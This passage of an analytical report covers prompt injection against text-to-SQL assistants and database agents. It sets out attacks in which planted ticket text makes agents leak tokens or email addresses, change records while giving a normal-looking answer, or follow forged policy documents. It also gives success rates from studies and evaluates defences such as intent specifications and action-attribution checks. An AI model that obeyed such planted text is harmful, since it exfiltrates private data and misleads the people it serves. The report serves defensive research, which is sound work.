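If the account has write access to the tickets table, customer 204 can now read the addresses on the website. The agent can still give the manager a good summary of last week's complaints, so the manager has no particular reason to look at the log.

An SQL chain can lose its protection if the assistant keeps earlier turns in the prompt, as many do to allow follow-up questions. When the manager asks a second question, the rows from the first may still be there. The model then reads the customer's line before it writes the new SQL statement, as it does in the agent's loop.

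Leaving conversations aside, a line in a ticket can have these effects:

| Effect | Plain SQL chain | SQL chain with the ticket among its sample rows | Database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | yes | yes | yes |
| Changed definition or filter | no | yes | yes |
| Extra read | no | yes, within its one statement | yes, in further statements |
| Write | no | yes, if the software and the account allow it | yes, if the software and the account allow it |
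| Wasted computation | a long answer at most | one slow query | many queries |

A changed filter is probably the hardest of these to notice. If the model leaves out every ticket that mentions kettles, the manager gets a list of complaints that looks complete but lacks the important ones. An extra read is easier to spot, and it may do no harm if the addresses appear only on the manager's screen, since the manager may be allowed to see them. It does harm when the addresses reach someone who isn't allowed to see them.

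Attacks that waste computation usually start with the user's own request. In all four such techniques that Wang and colleagues tested, the attacker types a question that sounds reasonable but takes an extreme amount of computation to answer. One question led an agent called LAMBDA to pair every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, and the agent stopped responding for 30 minutes. The study also describes how an outside contributor can slow down a query without writing any instruction. A few badly distributed values in a column that links two tables can make a join orders of magnitude slower, and the model can't predict this because it has little information about the tables' sizes or how their values are distributed.

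### False facts that contain no instruction

Suppose a competitor sends the support desk 40 false tickets saying that a kettle catches fire, and none of them addresses an assistant. When the manager asks for the week's most common complaint, the assistant counts correctly and reports fires. It has treated the tickets purely as data, as separating instructions from data requires, but the manager now wrongly believes the kettle is dangerous. A human analyst given the same tickets would probably have made the same mistake.

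One way to tell a planted fact from an embedded instruction is to ask whether the passage could be true. The kettle complaints could be true, but the Leeds customer's request for addresses couldn't, because it makes no claim. Grammar is a poor guide, as it was with the comment about pence. In Wang and colleagues' example, an analyst asks for total revenue. The revenue column has a comment with an instruction to use the amount as stored, but an attacker has uploaded a file with an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The file's instruction is worded as an order but works as a claim about how the company calculates revenue, and the agent would be right to follow it if that claim were true. No rule gives the column comment precedence, so the agent follows the file and reports a figure 50% too high.

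The study found that agents often resolve conflicts between sources in ways that an attacker can learn. Some followed a text document over the structured data in the database. Some chose whichever policy document looked newer or more detailed, so a forged one with a recent date could override the real one. In tests on two commercial products in May 2026, the Databricks agent blocked almost every attempt to make it take an unauthorised action. Yet these two kinds of false evidence misled both it and Google's BigQuery agent in at least 80% of cases.

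Better models may not help much against the most plausible planted rules. Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks through one agent framework with four different models, and a few kinds of planted rule succeeded with all four. One kind presents cutting off all values above a threshold as a normal statistical choice. Analysts sometimes have good reasons to cut off extreme values, so a model could not recognise the rule as hostile from its wording.

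Perfectly separating user intent from embedded instructions would not prevent this class of attack. Recording who wrote each passage and setting a rule for whose definition takes precedence would help, and Wang and colleagues recommend both. Neither measure would expose the 40 kettle tickets, because complaints are supposed to come from customers.

### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, a demonstration on a real database product combined an extra read with a write, much as the Leeds ticket does. Supabase provides databases to software developers and publishes an MCP server, a program that lets AI agents work with those databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. General Analysis, a research team, set up a support desk on Supabase and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Willison (2025) describes the demonstration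 in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a security vendor's blog post, describes a set-up with three accounts. Customers used an account that let them create their own tickets and messages and do nothing else. Support staff could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected as service_role, an account that can run any statement on any table. It is exempt from row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each account can see or change.

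The attacker, posing as a customer, submitted a ticket with instructions addressed to the Cursor agent. When a developer later asked the agent to list the latest tickets, it followed those instructions. It queried a private table of integration tokens, the keys that let a company's software log in to other services, and inserted the contents into the attacker's ticket as a new message. The attacker only had to reopen the ticket to read the tokens. The database allowed all of these statements because service_role has permission to run them.

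The attack needed the agent both to read the tokens and to write them into the ticket. If the agent had only read them, they would have appeared in front of the developer, who could open that table anyway. Without the read, it would have had nothing secret to put in the ticket. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from possible attackers, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Usually a user creates this combination by connecting several tools to one agent, but the Supabase server could supply all three parts by itself. Its documentation recommended a read-only mode, which would have prevented the write. Willison regards even a read-only connection as a serious risk and wanted Supabase to warn developers much more explicitly. An agent with read-only access to the database may still have another tool that can send an email or open a web page.

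Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025), accepts that connecting an agent to any company's live database without further safeguards risks a leak. It rejects the criticism that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says stays fully in force, although an MCP server may operate with higher privileges "as was this case". That is correct in a narrow sense, because the rules still governed the customers and the support staff, but they did nothing to protect the tokens because they didn't govern the account that the agent was using.

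In its reply, Supabase gives more detail about its own safeguards. It had wrapped query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warning on weaker models, which are more vulnerable to such attacks. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Supabase's main advice is now never to connect an agent to production data (the live database that customers depend on) and to use a test copy or anonymised data instead. It also recommends that developers keep the setting that requires them to approve each of the agent's actions, though it admits that people tire of doing so. Many of Supabase's own users may find the first recommendation hard to follow. In the same post, Supabase describes developers who work alone, build software largely by instructing an AI, and have only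 a production database.

All this was a demonstration on a database set up for the purpose. Supabase replied that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through MCP. Pedro and colleagues write that public reports of attacks like these destroying a customer's database "remain rare", and they don't name one. They cite three entries in public catalogues of software vulnerabilities, for frameworks that ran model-written SQL with too few checks. Wang and colleagues' evidence, from June 2026, also comes only from tests. None of these sources documents a confirmed case in which text planted in a database product led to the theft or loss of customer data. Pedro and colleagues suggest that companies may not disclose such cases, and that the systems are still fairly new. Some companies may also have missed an attack, since the log would show only valid statements from the assistant's own account.

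## How often do such attacks succeed in tests?

There are no confirmed thefts to count, so the evidence on how often planted text works comes from tests. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Models and agents differ, but much of the spread comes from how hard the researchers tried and what they counted as a success.

### Early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Pedro and colleagues attacked their simulated job marketplace, which ran on LangChain and a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They tried many attacks, picked seven representative ones, and ran each 20 times. The five entered through the question box succeeded every time. When the prompt template contained no restrictions, the chatbot ran whatever the attacker asked for, including a command to delete the users table. When the researchers added a rule against changing data, bluntly telling the model to ignore the rule failed, but asking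 it to act as a database assistant without limits worked.

The other two attacks use planted text. One, the false job posting that makes the chatbot say there are no jobs, succeeded in 100% of runs on the SQL chain and 60% on the agent. In the failed runs, the agent either left out the false posting or listed it among the real ones.

The other is a multi-step attack, which only an agent can carry out. The planted text makes the model run an UPDATE statement that replaces another user's email address with the attacker's, then a SELECT statement that answers the original question, so the person asking notices nothing. The attacker can then take over the account by requesting a password reset. The attack worked in all 20 runs.

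A 100% success rate here applies to one text that the researchers had already refined. They also set the model to give nearly the same output each time, so the 20 repetitions show that the text works reliably but not how many other texts would work.

Pedro and colleagues tested the attacks on seven models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Five were reliable enough to run both a chain and an agent, and every attack succeeded at least partly on all five. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the multi-step attack changed the email address, but the model then either mentioned the change in its answer or kept running UPDATE statements and never answered. The researchers attribute this to difficulty following complicated instructions, not to caution. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and required more elaborate attack text.

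To test software written by other people, the team installed five open-source applications on its own machines and hired two security analysts, who had at most three hours for each application. Across the combinations of application and model, 23 attacks were possible, and the analysts succeeded in 22. The team also trained a small model to write attack texts. Given 40 tries per attack, it succeeded in 11 of the 23. It failed in all eight planted-text attacks on GPT-4, though the analysts succeeded in every one. Testing with the automated tool alone would therefore have missed GPT-4's vulnerability to planted text in these applications.

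Two of the applications, Na2SQL and Dataherald, were immune to the multi-step attack because it needs both an additional SQL statement and permission to write. Na2SQL allows only one statement per request. Dataherald, an agent, can run several, but its code refuses any that would change data. The analysts still manipulated the answers of both applications.

### Six data agents and 14 techniques

The models in those tests are now obsolete. In a much broader study from June 2026, Wang and colleagues used more recent models. They tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. The databases covered subjects such as finance, e-commerce and marketing.

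For each of 14 techniques, a language model wrote five templates that work in different ways, and the researchers fitted each template to five databases. This gave 25 cases per technique and 350 in total. The researchers ran all 350 on five of the systems. They ran only 275 on BigQuery, because its agent supports only SQL and three of the techniques need more than SQL. They also replaced DB-GPT's original model, DeepSeek V3.2, with three others in turn and ran the 350 cases on each, for a total of 3,075 tests.

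The definition of success depends on the attacker's goal:

| Goal | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised action or output | it has any unauthorised effect, even one limited to a single answer |
| Wrong answer | the reported figure is within 10% of the figure the attacker wanted |
| Wasted resources | the request uses more than five times the tokens or time of a harmless one on the same database |

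Suppose true revenue is £100,000 and an attacker plants a rule to multiply it by 1.5. The attacker wants £150,000, so any answer between £135,000 and £165,000 counts as a success.

The threshold for unauthorised effects is low, and the consequences vary a lot. In DB-GPT with its original model, 40.7% of the 150 cases with this goal had some unauthorised effect. In 10.7% of the 150, the effect was limited to one answer, in 18.7% it lasted for the rest of the session, and in 11.3% it reached the agent's isolated container. None reached the host computer, but on the other three open-source agents, a few cases reached the host or files outside the permitted workspace.

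These are the success rates, in per cent, for the seven techniques in which the attacker plants content. All four models ran inside DB-GPT.

| What the attacker plants | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL in cells or comments | 44 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Python code or shell commands | 48 | 16 | 44 | 68 | 0 | not tested |
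| False claims about access rights | 0 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts in comments and notes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| False content in files that the agent converts into records | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 44 | not tested |
| A document that contradicts the database | 12 | 12 | 8 | 52 | 80 | 84 |
| A forged policy document | 44 | 28 | 28 | 36 | 80 | 88 |

Planted SQL succeeded in almost half the cases with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It never succeeded on Databricks, whose agent often cited its policy when it refused. But when a document contradicted the database, the Databricks agent gave the attacker's figure in 80% of cases, and BigQuery did so in 84%.

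The choice of model doesn't seem to explain those two high figures, because inside DB-GPT three of the four models followed the contradicting document in only 8% to 12% of cases. The test setup may partly explain them. The researchers gave BigQuery the documents as plain text, skipping the step in which the service would normally extract text from a file. The 84% therefore measures how often BigQuery follows a false document when it already has the text.

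Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the model redistributes risk rather than removing it. Their combined rates for all 14 techniques suggest a slightly more favourable reading. Of the 350 attacks, 64 succeeded with Sonnet 4.6, 60 with GPT-5.2, 58 with Gemini 3 Flash and 126 with DeepSeek V3.2. The first three models are about equally vulnerable overall but differ in which techniques succeed against them. Replacing DeepSeek with any of them roughly halved the number of successful attacks, a useful reduction, although about one attack in six still succeeded.

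Some results also depend on the threshold for counting an attack as successful. For documents that contradict the database, LAMBDA's rate is 24% when answers within 20% of the attacker's figure count, 16% at the standard 10%, and 4% at 1%. DeepAnalyze's rate is 100% at all three thresholds. The rates for wasted resources on the two commercial services (up to 80% on Databricks) deserve less weight because the standard definition relies on token counts and running times, which Wang and colleagues say only the open-source systems expose.

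### What 25 cases can show

A rate of 48% sounds fairly exact, but it means 12 successes in 25 cases. Another 25 cases of the same kind would probably have given a different number. To see how different, let $p$ be the true rate, the share of successes in an endless series of such cases, and let $\hat p$ be the share observed in $n$ cases. A common convention treats a true rate as compatible with the result if

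$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one. The factor 1.96 makes the resulting range include the true rate in about 95% of tests. With no successes, $\hat p$ is 0 and the condition simplifies to

$$p \le \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2},$$

which for 25 cases gives about 13%. The Databricks result of 0% for planted SQL is therefore compatible with a true rate of one in eight.

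| Result | Successes in 25 cases | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Planted SQL, Databricks | 0 | 0% to 13% |
| Planted SQL, BigQuery, Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 11% to 43% |
| Planted SQL, Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 27% to 63% |
| Planted SQL, GPT-5.2 | 12 | 30% to 67% |
| Contradicting document, Databricks | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| Contradicting document, BigQuery | 21 | 65% to 94% |

Planted SQL succeeded twice as often with GPT-5.2 as with Gemini 3 Flash, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is more vulnerable. Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing small counts, gives about a one in seven chance that two equally vulnerable models would show a gap at least this large. The corresponding chance for the gap between Databricks and BigQuery is about one in 45, so that difference is probably real. The gap between planted SQL and false documents on either service is far too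 large to be due to chance.

All of this assumes that the 25 cases are independent, but they come from only five templates, and a template that works on one database is more likely to work on the others. The results for converted files are consistent with this. All four models scored exactly 20%, or five successes in 25, as they would if one template worked on every database and the other four never did, though other patterns would give the same score. In the extreme case where the database made no difference, the test would amount to five independent cases, and zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 43%.

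Sampling error also does not measure how well the cases represent real attackers. Wang and colleagues state that their templates cover different versions of each technique and are not a random sample of possible attacks. They also did not change the attack texts in response to results. This makes the comparison between systems fair, but an attacker who can see the results will do better. In tests on general-purpose agents, *IterInject* (2026) reports 635 successful attacks, 616 of which succeeded only after a program had revised the original text.

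### Low success rates on a database that people use every day

A low success rate can still matter because planted text stays in the database, and the attack has another chance to work each time a request reads it. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) measured this with far more runs per model in *OMNI-LEAK*. In their simulated company, an orchestrator model receives the user's question and passes tasks to two agents, one that queries the employee database and one that sends email.

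The database has a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The SQL agent can access the private table only for privileged users, so an unprivileged attacker can't get the numbers by asking directly. Instead, the attacker puts text in the department-name column of the public table and waits for a privileged colleague to ask a question that brings the text into the prompt. The attack counts as successful only if the correct numbers arrive at the attacker's email address.

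The researchers combined ten attack texts, each in two versions, with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. Depending on the set-up, GPT-4.1-mini sent out the numbers in one of every 4 to 9 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash in one of every 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 in one of every 17 to 56. The attack succeeded in only one of the 3,000 runs with o4-mini and in none with Claude Sonnet 4. The size of the database made no consistent difference, and hiding the schema from the attacker didn't help much.

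Sonnet 4's perfect record depended on what the planted text asked for. In a version without the email agent, where the text asked for the private data to be copied into the public table, Sonnet 4 did so once in 78 requests on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its training against phishing may have made it treat unfamiliar email addresses as suspicious. When Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini read the database, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 requests. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction, so Sonnet 4 never received the suspicious original.

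If the success rate for one request is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent requests is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 1 in 500 attempts succeeds, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 500 requests. Naik and colleagues point out that a company of 100 people could make 500 requests in five days, presumably with one question per person per day. Only requests that bring the planted row into the prompt count, so text planted in a rarely read ticket would take much longer to reach that total. The formula also assumes that nobody notices the earlier failed attempts.

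### Web applications and the newest models

The same model can resist planted text in one application and follow it in another. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (August 2026), Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe tests they ran that April on a concert website they built, whose assistant can fetch web addresses. An attacker posts a concert review containing an instruction to open an internal administration page that outsiders can't reach. When another visitor asks about the concert, the assistant reads the review. The attack succeeds if the assistant fetches the page and repeats its private details. The researchers leave SQL for future work, so the study is only indirect evidence about databases.

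The planted review succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with Llama 3.3 and 5 of 10 with GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI. It never succeeded with the other five models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also resisted all the attacks the researchers typed directly into the chat. Techniques like those of Pedro and colleagues no longer worked on the newer models, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not try to improve the attack texts.

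They then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. The attack's successes fell to 0 of 10 with GPT-oss but rose to 10 of 10 with Llama 3.3. The researchers say the rules amplified the attack, but they had also changed the planted text to claim that the list had been extended, and that change alone might explain the increase.

The ten trials for each attack ran consecutively in a single conversation, so they weren't independent. Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer over the conversation, which suggests that earlier refusals influenced later ones. Even ten independent trials with no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%.

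A model's result in one application is evidently a poor guide to its result in another. None of the 10 attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded on the concert website, but 12 of 25 succeeded when SQL was planted inside DB-GPT. An order to open an administration page is plainly suspicious, whereas a fragment of SQL in a database may look like something the analysis needs. The DB-GPT test also had a looser definition of success, counting any unauthorised effect.

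Most of the later tests concern other tasks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, the newest being GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and found average attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%, depending on the model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted text in industrial documents and counted 1,953 successes in 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. Attacks that falsified the output succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 61% to 71% for attempts to extract information. The two commercial database services were also more vulnerable to false content than to forbidden actions.

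None of these studies tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest models of autumn 2026, on a database. Their developers may well have done so, but the public evidence on database tasks seems to end with models such as Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Attacks could succeed considerably less often against newer models. It would be risky to assume this for attacks that use false documents, because these don't require the model to do anything obviously forbidden.

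### Comparing each attack with a clean run

Suppose a tester wants to know what the planted line in the Leeds ticket does to the support desk's assistant. The tester makes two copies of the database that are identical except for that line. On each copy, the tester asks many times, in a new conversation each time, what customers in Leeds complained about last week. The tester then compares the statements, the contents of the tables and the answers. Two differences matter:

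$$\text{added attack success} = \Pr(\text{attacker's goal} \mid \text{planted}) - \Pr(\text{attacker's goal} \mid \text{clean}),$$

$$\text{lost usefulness} = \Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{clean}) - \Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{planted}).$$

Measuring attack success requires the clean copy because a model can do what the attacker wants by accident. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a test with long documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 met the attacker's goal in 5% of the job-application cases without any planted text. Such accidents are likely in text-to-SQL, where an ordinary mistake can add the email column or drop a filter. Wang and colleagues used a harmless run as the baseline for wasted resources. But for misleading content, they compared the answer only with the attacker's figure, so an agent that made the same error on its own would count as deceived.

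Planted text can stop a model from answering ordinary questions correctly far more often than the attack itself succeeds, so the attack success rate alone can understate the harm. On the largest database in Naik and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 answered 92.0% of ordinary questions correctly without planted text and 61.6% with planted text that quoted the schema. It sent the private numbers to the attacker in only about 1 request in 18. With o4-mini, the attack never succeeded in the same set-up, but correct answers fell from 100% to 78.2%.

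An agent can also look safe because it does very little. Attacks on DataInterpreter had low success rates in Wang and colleagues' tests, mainly because the agent often failed to connect to the database and so never reached the planted text. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) compared two coding agents on 30 cases. Attacks succeeded in 16.7% of cases with Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, and 23.3% with Codex, running GPT-5.4, a difference of two cases. Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of its assigned tasks, while Codex completed 70.0%, so these results are not a good reason to call Claude Code the safer choice for someone who needs the work done.

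The scoring method can also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues scored their runs in two ways, and the average success rate was 19.6% when a language model read the record and 15.4% when fixed checks were run on the final state of the computer. Fixed checks are fairly easy with databases, since a program can compare the tables before and after a request and search the log for columns that the request didn't need. A misleading summary of complaints is harder to score, because someone has to judge what an honest summary would have included.

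Finally, a success rate depends on what the researchers count as one attempt. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% are lower than those for DB-GPT, but they include every clumsy or exploratory attempt, and every model failed at least sometimes. With automated attacks, the rate can also depend on which models the attack program was trained against. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan used a program trained against Claude models, and the report therefore warns that comparisons between models need caution. An attack developed against one model may fail on another only because nobody has adapted it yet.

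## Can a system work out what the user meant and hold the query to it?

In most of these tests, the software ran any valid statement that the model wrote. Where a rule existed, such as Dataherald's refusal to change data, it was the same for every request. A system could instead record what each user asked for and compare each statement with that record before the database runs it. The model would be just as easy to mislead, but fewer of the resulting statements would run.

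### A specification for the Leeds request

This record is an intent specification. A language model can write it, provided that the model reads only the request and the trusted part of the schema. It must not see sample rows, matched values or earlier results, so the system has to do this step before it reads any records. For "What did customers in Leeds complain about last week?", the specification might be:

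| Part | What the request allows |
|---|---|
| Operation | one SELECT statement |
| Tables | tickets and customers, joined on customer_id |
| Columns returned | tickets.opened_on, tickets.message |
| Columns used only to join or filter | customer_id, customers.city, tickets.category |
| Filters | city is Leeds; category is complaint; opened_on from 28 September to 4 October 2026 |
| Form of output | all matching rows, summarised for the manager |

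A model then writes the SQL statement, reading whatever data it needs. An ordinary parser turns the statement into a syntax tree, in which every table, column and condition is labelled. Other software compares the tree with the specification and allows the statement, refuses it or asks the user.

With $q$, $m$ and $u$ again standing for the request, the trusted schema and the untrusted text, let $g$ be the step that writes the specification $I$, and $A(I)$ the set of statements that $I$ allows. Then

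$$I = g(q, m), \qquad s = f(q, m, u), \qquad \text{run } s \text{ only if } s \in A(I).$$

The untrusted text can still change the statement $s$, but it can't change $A(I)$, because $g$ never reads that text. A planted line can therefore only steer the model from one allowed statement to another, or make it write a forbidden one, which stops the request. The smaller $A(I)$ is, the more protection this gives.

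### Three statements

The correct statement, given in full at the start of this report, matches the specification on every point, so the database runs it.

Now suppose that a planted line has persuaded the model to add other customers' email addresses:

```sql
SELECT tickets.opened_on, tickets.message,
       (SELECT string_agg(email, ', ') FROM customers) AS contacts
FROM tickets
```

The rest of the statement is unchanged. The function string_agg joins many values into one piece of text, so every row of the result would contain every customer's email address. A check on tables alone would pass this query because the specification allows the customers table. A search for the text "customers.email" would also miss it. But the syntax tree contains a third returned column, and the schema shows that its contents come from customers.email, so the comparison fails.

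The last statement stays within the allowed columns but has lost its first filter:

```sql
WHERE tickets.category = 'complaint'
  AND tickets.opened_on >= '2026-09-28'
  AND tickets.opened_on < '2026-10-05';
```

The manager would get complaints from every city and believe that they all came from Leeds.

| Check | Correct statement | Email addresses added | Leeds filter dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
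| Operation | pass | pass | pass |
| Tables | pass | pass | pass |
| Columns returned | pass | fail | pass |
| Filters | pass | fail, because the inner query reads all customers | fail |
| Decision | allow | refuse | send back to the model, or ask |

A missing filter is more often a mistake than an attack, so it makes sense to return the SQL statement to the model with the reason. But nothing in the request could explain the email addresses, so refusing is safer in that case.

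How strictly should the software compare filters? It might seem enough to require that every returned row satisfies the specification. But an added condition that hides every ticket about kettles would pass that test, since the remaining rows are still complaints from Leeds last week. With $W_I$ for the filters in the specification and $W_s$ for those in the statement, the software therefore has to check

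$$W_s \Leftrightarrow W_I,$$

so that the two select exactly the same rows. The same goes for a row limit that the request didn't ask for. No program can decide such an equivalence for every possible SQL condition, so a practical checker would accept simple conditions and refuse, or query, the ones it can't analyse.

A check this strict can also stop ordinary requests. A specification with exact filters, joins and limits is almost a second SQL query, and a model can get it wrong too. If the specification and the statement are each right 90% of the time, independently, both are right only 81% of the time, and the check would stop nearly one in five ordinary requests even without an attack. Even a correct specification can cause a false alarm. The one above says "Leeds", but the city column may hold "LEEDS", so the software needs a way to match stored spellings without leaving the decision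 to a model that has read the tickets.

### Systems that already do part of the comparison

No published test seems to cover the whole procedure on a database with planted text. Several text-to-SQL systems contain parts of it, mainly to prevent ordinary errors. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes an assistant for road-crash data that creates a structured record of the user's intent before writing the SQL. The model that writes the SQL receives both the question and the record, but is instructed to treat the question as authoritative and the record as supporting guidance. Separate software then checks that the statement only reads data and that its tables and columns exist. According to the paper, these controls "do not determine whether the query expresses the intended analysis", so the system records the user's intent but doesn't enforce it.

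*GROUND* (2026) stores approved definitions of business figures, with the filters and joins that each one requires, and enforces them. If a query lacks a required filter, uses a forbidden join or counts order lines where it should count orders, the software sends the model a list of the faults, and the model may revise the query up to three times or abstain. Another check requires a condition that restricts each user to their own dealer, and rejects a query that widens it. However, nearly all these requirements come from the company and apply whoever is asking. The Leeds filter comes only from the manager's request, so a check of this kind would not detect that it was missing. One rule does depend on the question, and flags a query without a date filter when the question mentions a period. The evaluation scores answers with the same checks that correct them, so a good score shows agreement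 with GROUND's rules and not necessarily with what a user wanted.

*PV-SQL* (2026) comes closer to deriving a specification from the request. A language model extracts constraints, such as a limit, a request for distinct values or a filter on a particular value, from the question and its accompanying notes. Rules then check the SQL for those constraints. PV-SQL also runs exploratory queries beforehand to learn how values are written in the database. This would create a security risk if the model extracted the constraints after reading those values, because a planted row could then alter the list meant to catch it.

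### Does the action serve the user's task?

For agents that use many tools, researchers have mostly tried something looser than a specification. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether every action serves the user's task, instead of whether it looks harmful. In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, but a line in the menu's footer tells the assistant to add instructions and a cost breakdown for every other dish. The line doesn't look malicious, but the user didn't ask for the extra information.

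Task Shield uses a language model to extract instructions from each message, including the agent's own plans and the output of its tools. The model gives each instruction $e$ a score $c(e,t)$ between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each of the user's tasks $t$. Task Shield then adds up the scores,

$$C_e = \sum_{t} c(e, t),$$

and treats the instruction as misaligned if $C_e$ is 0. It blocks misaligned tool calls and reminds the agent of what the user wanted.

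Jia and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for agents that plan travel, handle office documents, make bank payments and post on Slack. With GPT-4o and the strongest of three standard attacks, the results in per cent were:

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Task Shield | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Task Shield |
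|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 11.43 | 1.43 | 64.29 | 72.86 |
| Office documents | 40.42 | 0.42 | 24.17 | 62.50 |
| Banking | 62.50 | 6.25 | 69.44 | 82.64 |
| Slack | 92.38 | 0.95 | 63.81 | 64.76 |
| All | 47.69 | 2.07 | 50.08 | 69.79 |

These improvements are large, but they come from one trial per task on a model that is now old. AgentDojo has no database tasks, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on any. There is reason to doubt that the figures would carry over, because a hijacked agent in AgentDojo often has to call a tool that the task doesn't need, such as one that sends money. A simpler defence that only removes unneeded tools cut the attack success rate to 6.84%. A database agent may have just one tool, which runs SQL, so harmless and harmful calls would differ only in the SQL statement.

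The scoring rule handles such details poorly. A statement that reads complaints from every city contributes something to a request about complaints in Leeds, so it would score above zero and Task Shield would let it run. Task Shield would probably catch a separate query for everyone's email addresses. It is less clear whether it would catch a request for the addresses hidden inside an otherwise correct statement, since most of that statement does serve the task.

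### Which text caused the action?

Another approach is to find out where an action came from. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same action can have an innocent or a hostile origin. An agent might send an email because the user wanted it to or because a document told it to, and the email alone may not show which.

AgentSentry saves the agent's state each time a tool returns text, before the agent acts on it. It then reruns the model from that state under four combinations of the user's input and the retrieved text, without letting any action take effect. In the most important comparison, it keeps the user's request and replaces the retrieved text with a version that has the instructions removed and the facts left in. If the agent proposes the action only with the original text, the action depends on something in that text. AgentSentry also tracks these comparisons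 over several steps, because planted text may take effect gradually. When it finds this dependence, it continues the task with the cleaned text and a revised action.

This tests the separation requirement on one well-chosen pair of texts by checking whether $f(q, m, u)$ equals $f(q, m, u')$. In the Leeds example, $u$ would be the ticket with the planted line and $u'$ the same ticket without it. If the planted line caused a query for all email addresses, the second run would not produce that query. Both runs would still spell the city "LEEDS", because the cleaned ticket keeps the information about spelling.

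Zhang and colleagues tested their defence on AgentDojo with three models and three kinds of standard attack, and no attack succeeded. They tested adaptive attacks separately. Under attack, the agents completed 76.10% of their tasks on average, 1.84 to 7.60 percentage points more than with the best competing defence for each model. On tasks without an attack, the false alarm rate was 2.06% to 5.15%. The tests used general agents and have not been repeated on databases, although database records are among the sources they treat as untrusted.

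The cleaning is the weak point, because something has to decide which words in the ticket are instructions and which are facts. The comment about amounts in pence showed how unreliable that distinction can be. A promise of 20% off, as in ticket 4712, is both a fact for the assistant to use and a reason to change the database. Cleaning would also leave in the forty false reports of burning kettles, since they contain no instructions.

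Several related methods differ mainly in what they remove before running the model again. Zhang and colleagues describe three of them. MELON masks parts of the run and looks for inconsistencies, CausalArmor removes segments of the retrieved text to measure their influence, and AttriGuard tests each tool call separately.

### When the request has more than one reading

All of this assumes that the system has correctly interpreted what the user meant. "Last week" already had two readings, and if the specification silently uses one, the system will reject a SQL statement that uses the other.

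*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) is a benchmark of questions that stay ambiguous even for someone who can see the database. "What activities does each gym offer?" could call for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all gyms share. In a request for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the contract condition might apply to both groups or only to the editors. If someone asks who issued a financial product, the answer might be the bank, the branch or both. The best model tested, Llama 3 70B, found 30.7% of the valid readings of ambiguous questions when told that a question might have several. On clear versions of the questions, it found the right query 64.5% of the time. Without worked examples, no model gave every valid reading for more than 1.9% of the ambiguous questions.

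Models have improved a lot at SQL since then but less at mentioning alternatives. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested this with sets of three requests that differ only in whether they leave a choice open, ask for one reading, or ask for the other. Suppose two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. The "average rental price per day" is $2.00 if the system averages the daily prices ($3 and $1), but $1.50 if it divides the average price by the average number of days.

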